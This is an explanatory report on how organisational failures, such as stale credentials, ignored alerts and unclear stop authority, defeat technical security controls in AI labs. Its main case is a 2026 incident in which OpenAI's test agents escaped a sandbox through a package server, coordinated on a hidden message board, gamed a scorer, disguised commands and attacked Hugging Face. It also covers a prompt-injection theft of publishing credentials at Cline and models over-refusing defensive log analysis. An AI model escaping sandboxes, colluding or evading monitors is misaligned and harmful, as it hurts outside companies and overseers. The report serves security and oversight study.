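# How organisational failures defeat technical security controls in AI development and deployment

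## Technical controls and the organisational work they depend on

AI developers, and the companies that build products on their models, protect their systems with technical controls. A technical control is a mechanism built into a system to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as an access check or a monitor that raises an alarm. Most of these controls also depend on people to review proposed changes before approving them, close unused accounts or respond to alarms. If that work stops, the control can stay in place for years while protecting very little. In several of the security incidents that AI companies reported in 2025 and 2026, a control was in place but people had stopped doing the work it depended on.

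Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants on McHire, a site with an AI chatbot from Paradox.ai. The site steered McDonald's users to single sign-on, a central login that the employer controls. This is a sound way to manage access, but the site also had a smaller link for Paradox's own staff. In July 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry described in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh, how they followed that link and logged in with 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. A second flaw, in how the site decided who may see which record, then gave them access to real applicants' data. Krebs on Security (2025) put the exposure at 64 million records, with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

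Paradox.ai replied that, by its records, only the researchers had accessed the account from outside the company. It said that nobody had logged in between 2019 and the researchers' access, and that the account "frankly, should have been decommissioned". The technology consultant Tony Smales told Communications of the ACM that the company had made the account for in-house testing and never removed it from production (the live systems and data that customers depend on). The failure was that nobody deleted a test account for about six years. Nothing in these reports points to a fault in the sign-on system itself.

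### Four controls

Code review requires a second person to examine and approve a change before it takes effect. The system that stores the code blocks the change from being merged into the main version until that person approves it. A publishing pipeline, the automated steps that build software and release it to users, often does the rest with no human involved, so the reviewer can be the last person to look at the change. Review also matters for system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a language model before any user speaks to it. These are written in ordinary prose, and altering one sentence can change the model's behaviour for everyone.

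A reviewer's chance of catching a security gap depends partly on how the gap arose. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It lists the usual ways that security gaps arise by accident, which are human error, several seemingly unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks, and changes by people who lack the security background to understand what they are changing. A reviewer with that background has a fair chance of catching the first and third kinds, but a poor chance of catching gaps that build up across many changes, since each change looks harmless by itself. The software can check that a second account clicked "approve", but not that anyone read the change.

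A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system who or what is asking for access. Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage from a stolen credential, because the thief can reach only what the rightful holder could. Organisations weaken this protection when they use shared or long-lived credentials. A shared credential is used by several people, programs or environments, so nobody can trace its use to one of them or withdraw it from one alone. If twenty programs hold the same key and one leaks it, cancelling the key also cuts off the other nineteen, which tempts people to delay cancelling it. A long-lived credential stays valid for months or years unless someone revokes it.

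Organisations fix a leaked credential by rotating it, which means replacing it with a new one and making the old one invalid. Somebody has to know that the credential exists before they can do this. The security company GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies*. Credentials that expire automatically reduce this work, though somebody has to set them up.

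An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as running commands or calling other systems. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless for many tests, because agents need to install software packages and sometimes read web pages. In OpenAI's research environment before the 2026 incident, some workloads had no internet access by design, others had limited browsing or package installation, and the strictness of the rules varied. OpenAI says it had balanced security against utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That approach is reasonable, but it makes every opening in the sandbox depend on a judgement about how capable the models are. Because the models keep getting more capable, somebody has to keep a list of the openings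 and review it.

Monitoring software checks logs, network traffic or a model's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An alert should lead to incident response, which is the work of noticing a security problem, assessing it, containing it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by halting a workload or cutting its access. NIST, the US standards agency, used to present incident response as a separate job for a separate team, when organisations usually recovered from an incident within a day or two. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) spreads the work across the whole organisation because recovery now often takes weeks or months. NIST also expects a response policy to state which roles have the authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment.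 Without that statement, an engineer on call at night may understand an alert but not know whether they are allowed to stop a colleague's expensive run.

| Control | What the mechanism does | Organisational assumption behind it | A sign that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Blocks a change until a second person approves it | Nobody can merge alone, administrators included, and the reviewer reads the change | Approval of a long change within seconds |
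| Credential with least privilege | Proves who or what is asking, and limits what they can reach | The credential has one holder and a known owner, who revokes it when the need ends | A test login from 2019 that still works |
| Sandbox | Keeps a running program away from other systems | Someone knows every opening in the boundary and rechecks it when models or supporting services change | An internal service with a route to the internet that nobody has listed |
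| Monitoring and incident response | Raises an alert when activity looks wrong | Someone reads the alert and has the authority to stop the work | Responders who must look for a manager before they can halt anything |

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reach a similar view about critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They treat an organisation's capacity to respond as a separate dimension of risk, and argue that where it is weak, containment fails and every other risk grows. Their literature review is qualitative, so it gives reasons to expect this effect but does not estimate its size.

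### Layers, holes and shared causes

Any single control can fail, so security engineers stack several, and an attacker who gets past one meets the next. This is called layered defence, or defence in depth. The best-known image of it comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

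Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and broken rules of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. His examples include understaffing, time pressure, unworkable procedures and "untrustworthy alarms". Paradox's forgotten test account fits the description of a latent condition well, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar dormant weaknesses across 60 studies of AI engineering. The operators at Chernobyl wrongly switched off one safety system after another, but Reason argued that such acts nearly always have earlier causes within the organisation. An investigation that ends with the operators leaves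 those causes in place for the next crew.

The Swiss cheese model can mislead because latent conditions weaken several layers of defence at once. Understaffing, for example, makes the reviewer hurry and the on-call engineer dismiss alerts in the same week. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) summarised the model as one in which the holes in the layers open and close at random. Adding layers would be a very effective remedy if that were so, but it helps less when the holes share a cause.

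A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are three layers, each of which fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of a common cause, meaning a single event or condition that disables all three. The total is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times higher. The figures are only illustrative, but they bring out something general: the common cause sets a floor that extra layers can't get below. A fourth layer with the same 10% failure rate lowers the total from 5.10% to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to 2.6%. Nor does it help much to test the layers one by one. Each would fail in 14.5% of trials (the common 5%, plus 10% of the remaining 95%), and an engineer who multiplied the three results together would expect a total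 of 0.3%.

Nuclear plants face this problem because they rely on duplicate safety equipment. Mitchell wrote in *A Cause-Defense Approach to the Understanding and Analysis of Common Cause Failures*, a report from the US laboratory Sandia, that single events often undo the reliability that duplication offers in theory, and that such events are usually major contributors to the risk of running a plant. The shared cause may be physical, like vibration, but University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* also lists miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical examples, and these depend on how people work. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find that an operator performed badly on one component, they raise that component's failure probability in the risk model, as well as the probability that its duplicates fail with it. In the agency's experience, the added risk of joint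 failure is often a substantial part of the result. The NRC therefore treats one lapse as evidence about everything the same organisation maintains in the same way.

AI development has shared causes of failure too. One administrator credential may be enough to approve a change, open the sandbox and switch off the monitor. A supplier can be a shared cause across companies. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three competing developers involved one outside testing firm. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. That independence should extend to staffing, because controls that are separate on a network diagram may still depend on the same few overworked people. Safety estimates can miss this dependence entirely. *Unsafe at any AUC*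 (2026), which compares AI with past industrial disasters, points out that technical estimates tend to use the failure rates of components "when properly maintained", and whether they are properly maintained depends on the organisation.

### Absent, bypassed or ignored

A control can fail to prevent harm because it was absent, because it was bypassed, or because it worked but people ignored its output. An incident at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, involved all three.

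In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, deliberately opened to the internet behind a Google login (METR, 2026). The server held a credential for METR's general account with a model developer. The researcher had relied on AI to write the app, and a bug in it silently switched off the login check. An intruder got in, obtained the credential from one of the agents, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks.

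The key had no spending limit. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to limit their use, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on that kind of key. The login check was bypassed through a defect rather than anyone's decision. METR's staff ran such large evaluations that they had grown used to "lots of weird rate limit and API errors", many of them spurious, so they did not read the new ones as a sign of theft. Some staff also never saw the data on rate-limited requests, because the internal dashboard did not show it to everyone. After the theft, METR formalised a security review for researchers who put applications on the public internet, tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on outside machines, added spending alerts where it could, and began removing "noise" alerts.

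The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a control was absent, the organisation can build it. If people bypassed a control, they will probably bypass a second one of the same kind until somebody finds out why, whether the reason was a deadline, a habit or a badly designed tool. If people ignored an alert, more monitoring may make matters worse by adding noise. "Ignored" also has to cover alerts that people investigate but that do not lead to containment. On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI investigated an alert about unusual network activity, correctly traced it to a test run, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

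Some cases can be described as either a bypassed control or a missing one. One could say that the staff link on McHire bypassed single sign-on, or that the staff login never had a proper control. Either way, the remedy is to remove the account and put the staff login behind the same protection as everyone else's.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public evidence about these failures comes from incident reports written by the organisations involved. They have the logs, and no outsider could have reconstructed METR's three weeks without them. But they also decide whether to publish. Google knew by July 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during testing, but disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* got in touch, as Willison (2026) noted. Google's explanation was that the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each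 intrusion once it determined that the target was real. Even harmless incidents are worth publishing. Reason argued that without detailed analysis of near misses, an organisation has no way of finding the situations in which its people repeatedly make mistakes.

Whoever writes a report also chooses its frame. OpenAI limited its account to "technical lessons" and left the way its staff handle such incidents to a separate review, though it conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios was working from the same OpenAI report, so its wording is a harsher judgement and not additional evidence. METR showed its text to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and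 disclosed that it had made minor wording changes at their suggestion. Framing also affects findings. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues that an investigator's initial model of accidents shapes the procedure and, through it, the results. An investigator who sets out to find a software vulnerability will tend to find one and stop there.

Aviation investigators routinely go further and examine maintenance schedules, training and communication failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends that investigations of AI incidents do the same, including checking whether a company ignored warnings from its own tests before deployment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and cautions that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

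An incident report can show that a reviewer skipped a change or that a credential stayed valid, and often how that led to harm, but not how common such lapses are. Organisations rarely publish the skipped reviews that did no damage or the alerts that someone answered in time, so a company can't use a count of published incidents to estimate how likely its own shared credential is to cause an incident.

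## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: a shared credential and warnings that did not stop the tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its staff had come across the agents' unauthorised activity three times in the seven weeks before the attack. The longest pause in testing that followed lasted about two days.

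### The package server and its shared credential

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it to break in. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to learn how capable the model is and what safeguards it needs. To measure the model's full ability, OpenAI runs the tests without the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking requests. Without those filters, the sandbox is the main protection for computers outside the test.

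Each run had its own container, a walled-off space on a server where the agent could run commands and install software. OpenAI didn't want every container to contact public sites for software packages, so it ran its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads packages, stores them and passes them on. This reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable, but it also gave the containers access to a server that could reach the internet.

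Agents fetched packages using a credential that many research workloads shared "by design". OpenAI has not explained the choice further, but the likely reason is convenience. Containers last for a single run and one experiment can start thousands of them, so giving each its own credential would have required an automated system to issue and cancel them. A credential meant for downloading software packages also looks unattractive to attackers.

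The shared credential caused problems even before anyone attacked the server. Agents used it to leave files on Artifactory for other agents to read, without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to make such actions traceable, but nobody could tell from the shared login which agent had written which file.

### Three warnings

The agents began exchanging messages after OpenAI unintentionally gave them tasks they could not do. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until Artifactory became a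 message board, which OpenAI had not intended.

By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact websites for them. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether the team reported what it saw or whether anyone considered stopping the runs.

Whatever the team did, the agents kept their access to Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that on 11 June the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model that could use the same server. This model later led the attack on Hugging Face. The missed warning therefore allowed a few weeks of rule-breaking and also let the new model train in an environment where forbidden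 shortcuts worked.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory to give the shared credential administrator rights, and then created new administrator accounts. The next day, responders investigated an alert about a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to see which network services answer. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network, but the on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

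OpenAI has not published their reasons. One plausible explanation is that models in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so network scanning can look like normal test activity. Once responders found a legitimate source for the traffic, they may have considered the alert explained. But the test assigned each agent a specific target, and Artifactory was not one of the targets. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

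Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and brought it down, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. Responders found an unauthorised account and add-ons that could run commands on the server. The compromise gave the agents the same powers as the server's administrators. OpenAI now acted quickly. It took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

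These repairs make sense when an outsider has broken into a server, but here the intruders were OpenAI's own test runs, and the company restarted them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, partly explains why. The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, who were deciding whether to restart the tests, did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. One team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified its role on 27 June, but this information had not reached those leaders.

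It would have been relevant to their decision. When a hole is closed, agents working alone must each start again, whereas if they share notes, one agent that finds a new hole can tell all the others within hours. OpenAI's rebuild had wiped the old message board, but only as a side effect, and nobody was watching for a new one.

### The attack and its discovery

The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's own chronology.

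| Date and time | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Regain internet access through the rebuilt server | |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Start a new message board, using folder names as messages | |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Run commands in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Share 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users | OpenAI launches more agents on 10 and 11 July |
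| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on such a server | |
| 13 July | Copy private code | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Make unusual requests involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert |
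| 19 July, 14:43 | Read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets for its users, and downloaded four private code repositories. Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently counted the agents involved, using OpenAI's transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

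OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never used the board. Of the 533 agents that were active there as the attack got going, over 90% quickly took part. Many of the other participants came from the batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, without knowing that it was adding agents to an attack in progress.

Wijk and colleagues examined what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies. Their figures are independent evidence of the attack's scale, but the public account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, still relies on OpenAI's own statements.

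OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach late and partly by chance. On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known about the breach for a week.

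The alert of 19 July did lead to containment, but responders only began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours later, and the agents read the 956 secrets in the meantime. These included master keys for Artifactory and, as Axios noted, credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI has not reported that the agents used them to switch off any monitoring. Still, the secrets store was a possible common cause of failure, because it held keys both to the server that the agents had attacked and to the tool meant to detect such attacks.

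Stopping the model everywhere took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work with this family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### Hugging Face's defences

The agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials. On 10 July, they shared 14 user tokens that they had found in a public Hugging Face dataset, each of which gave write access to the platform. In May, other agents had found six exposed tokens in the same way. Users had presumably published the tokens by mistake, and nobody had revoked them.

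A user's token should not give access to the company's internal systems, and these tokens did not do so directly. The agents used them to upload datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software, which gave them control of a worker, where they collected more credentials. Within 13 hours of running code on that single worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They also obtained credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging. A worker that opens files from strangers is an obvious point of attack, so least privilege is especially important there.

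Hugging Face said the agents accessed five datasets, apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test, and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It said the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face also detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests the weekend slowed its response, although Hugging Face does not say so.

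Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and rotated the stolen credentials, then began rotating others as a precaution. The wider rotation made sense because, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents regained access whenever the defenders closed one path. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists mass rotation among the measures that worked.

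Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own servers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

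Logs have limits as evidence, though. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company inferred that the agent wanted the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers and wanted to make them look honestly obtained.

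### How much of the failure was organisational

Several outside experts have blamed OpenAI's handling of the warnings more than its software. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a member of IANS's expert panel, who calls the handling "nothing short of negligence". Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add the monitoring needed to catch them doing it again. The argument is strong because it depends only on what responders had found by 5 July, not on anyone having understood the message board.

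In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated" environment from which the models escaped by finding a previously unknown flaw. It did not mention the warnings of May and June. The flaws were real. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. No company can repair a flaw that nobody knows about, and in July the agents escaped through a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just blocked.

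That defence is stronger for May than for July. By 5 July, OpenAI had seen its agents find and exploit an unknown flaw in Artifactory, so it had good reason to expect them to find another. It could also have chosen a remedy that did not depend on Artifactory being free of flaws. On 20 July it blocked the test environment's access to Artifactory and initially denied the workloads all outbound network access. It later removed the server from the environment altogether. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these steps were impossible two weeks earlier. They would have slowed research, and OpenAI acknowledged that the strict controls it introduced after the attack did so.

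Training also contributed. OpenAI found that its models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button to do so. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time that way, and training rewarded it. The tests added pressure, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

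Nobody at OpenAI intended to teach this behaviour, and the company says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task is solvable. But it already used software to check for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It had concentrated that monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and not on research runs. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. So the rewards help to explain why the agents attacked other systems, but not why the company took so long to notice.

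Staff deserve some allowance for hindsight, because three warnings look obvious on a timeline and OpenAI has not published how many other alerts they handled in those weeks. The advice of 27 June is easier to excuse than the restart of 7 July, because the on-call staff were dealing with a port sweep that had a plausible source, whereas the people who restarted the tests knew that agents had taken over a server. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack unless somebody had also dealt with the message board. Flaws and training explain most of the agents' first escape, but the attack on Hugging Face also required an organisational failure, the decision to put the same kind of agents back in front of the same kind of server.

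The shared credential played a smaller part in the attack than its use in June suggests. Agents used it to take over Artifactory on 26 June, but OpenAI had removed it from new workloads by 6 July, and two days later the agents were exchanging messages through a part of the server that required no login. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so individual credentials might not have prevented the messages. But they would have made it easier in June to trace the port sweep to particular agents and cut off only those. By July the greater weakness was the server itself, which the Cloud Security Alliance described as shared infrastructure "with broader access than it needed".

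### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It says the current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized", which a competent monitor should flag.

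The claim is weaker as evidence about the next incident. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring, specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and a detector will naturally do well on the case its designers studied. OpenAI also has not published how often the system raises false alarms.

The claim is also imprecise about timing. The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page at 04:00 on 10 July would fit the claim. By then the agents had been on the internet for two days and had broken into the application on Modal. OpenAI may well mean a much earlier page, but it has not given a time.

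The two accounts also differ somewhat on how far the records can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made one command look like another, all in small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and not human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that they were trying to disguise their reasoning. This favours a monitor that reads the reasoning over one that sees only the commands, at least for these models.

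Earlier detection gives staff more time, but they still have to decide whether to act. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, let the run continue.

### The new response rules and 20 September

OpenAI's remedial plan addresses that decision as well as the technology. The company is running high-risk code in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, and it bars such workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in the research environment. For staff who respond to alerts, it is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan.

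The procedure starts with severity triggers, which are written descriptions of behaviour that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would have met that description in May, whether or not the team that saw it considered it important. The plan will also state who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart, so that a named person would be responsible for a decision like the one on 7 July.

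For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Staff now need evidence to let a run continue, whereas in June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection, so the two limits together allow about an hour, compared with the more than five hours it took on 19 July.

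The plan depends heavily on what counts as a false positive. The responders on 27 June had an accurate explanation for the port sweep, and a tired engineer under time pressure could treat an explained alert as a false positive. Clear severity triggers should prevent this, but OpenAI was still developing them when it described the plan in August. It was also building tools to halt tests across the company and a mechanism to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

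If California's complaint against OpenAI is accurate, an episode on 20 September fell into that gap. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, an agent based on an internal research model escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

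Detection within minutes would be a great improvement on the summer. Two hours is four times the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set for ruling out a real problem, though it isn't clear that the limit applied. The monitoring system may have rated the alert too low to page anyone, or staff may have received a page and taken too long to deal with it. These problems would need different fixes. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 July, 19 July and 20 September were Sundays. Four dates are too few to blame weekend staffing, which OpenAI has not mentioned, but its agents work through the weekend, so someone who can apply the 30-minute rule needs to be on duty then too.

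## Cline, Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026: stolen credentials that stayed valid

OpenAI's responders let a test run continue in June because they saw no need to stop it. Earlier in 2026, Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, and Aqua Security, which maintains the security scanner Trivy, did act when they learned that outsiders might hold their credentials. Both rotated credentials, but in each case at least one credential in an attacker's hands still worked afterwards, and somebody used it to publish altered software.

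### Cline's unanswered report

Cline's tool writes and edits code for programmers, who install it as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. The company develops it publicly on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline's staff set up Anthropic's Claude model to sort these issues. They let the model run commands and let any GitHub user trigger it.

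A stranger could therefore write instructions into an issue and have the model carry them out. Cline had set up the sorting job so that it could read the code but not change it. However, the job shared temporary storage with the job that built the "nightly" test releases, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the second job and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

Despite their name, Cline's "nightly" credentials could publish production releases as well as test releases. The security researcher Khan (2026) explained in *Clinejection* that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, not to a single extension. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, can limit a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

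Cline later pointed out that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. But that approval was a step in Cline's own publishing pipeline, and a thief with the credential could bypass the pipeline by publishing directly to the registry.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's advertised security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He emailed a last time on 7 February and received a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, he published his findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

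To fix the problem, somebody at Cline only had to read the report and switch off a seven-week-old convenience feature. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, confirms that Cline did nothing about the report until Khan went public, but gives no reason.

The silence mattered because somebody else had found the flaw in the meantime. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses public GitHub records to reconstruct how an unknown user attacked Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Khan had been testing the flaw on a publicly visible copy of Cline's code, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the technique there. Testing it in public was a lapse on Khan's part, but his decision to publish the article did not start the attack. Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, which fits Bargury's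 dates. Bargury reasonably infers that the same person went on to publish the altered version.

If Cline had switched off the sorting job within 26 days of the report, the attacker would probably have found nothing to exploit. By 9 February the credentials had probably been stolen, and from then on the only useful fix was to revoke them.

### The wrong token

Cline's staff started rotating credentials that day. They replaced the two marketplace credentials, but on npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed zero active tokens. That page did not list the exposed token, so the count could not confirm that it had been revoked.

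The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for one of the marketplaces. Khan passed this second warning on to the company. Cline replied on 11 February that it had fully rotated its credentials and that any earlier tokens were "revoked and no longer valid". It had also compared its releases since 21 December with its source code and found nothing unauthorised.

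That audit was worth doing, but it could only show whether anyone had already used the credentials. The anonymous email raised the question of whether they still worked. Cline could have checked by sending npm a harmless request with the old token and seeing whether npm refused it.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who installed that version. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It told Khan he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

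Cline describes the impact as low because the program itself had not changed, OpenClaw is not malware, and the editor extension was unaffected. Bargury objects that few incidents are more severe than one in which an outsider can publish under a company's name. Cline is describing what the intruder did, while Bargury is describing what the intruder could have done. Bargury's is the better measure of Cline's defences, because nothing Cline had done limited the intruder to a harmless change. The danger may also have been greater before 9 February, when the attacker could have held the marketplace credentials for the editor extension, which Khan says has millions of users. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

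Cline has since removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using shared storage in any job that handles publishing credentials. It publishes to npm with short-lived credentials that its pipeline obtains for each release, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal. Staff who rotate a credential must now check the credential itself, for example by testing that it no longer works, rather than rely on a dashboard. These are good remedies for the theft of credentials and the failure to revoke them. Cline also promised a formal process with deadlines for answering outside reports, but it was still setting this up when it published its account on 24 February.

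### Trivy's rotation

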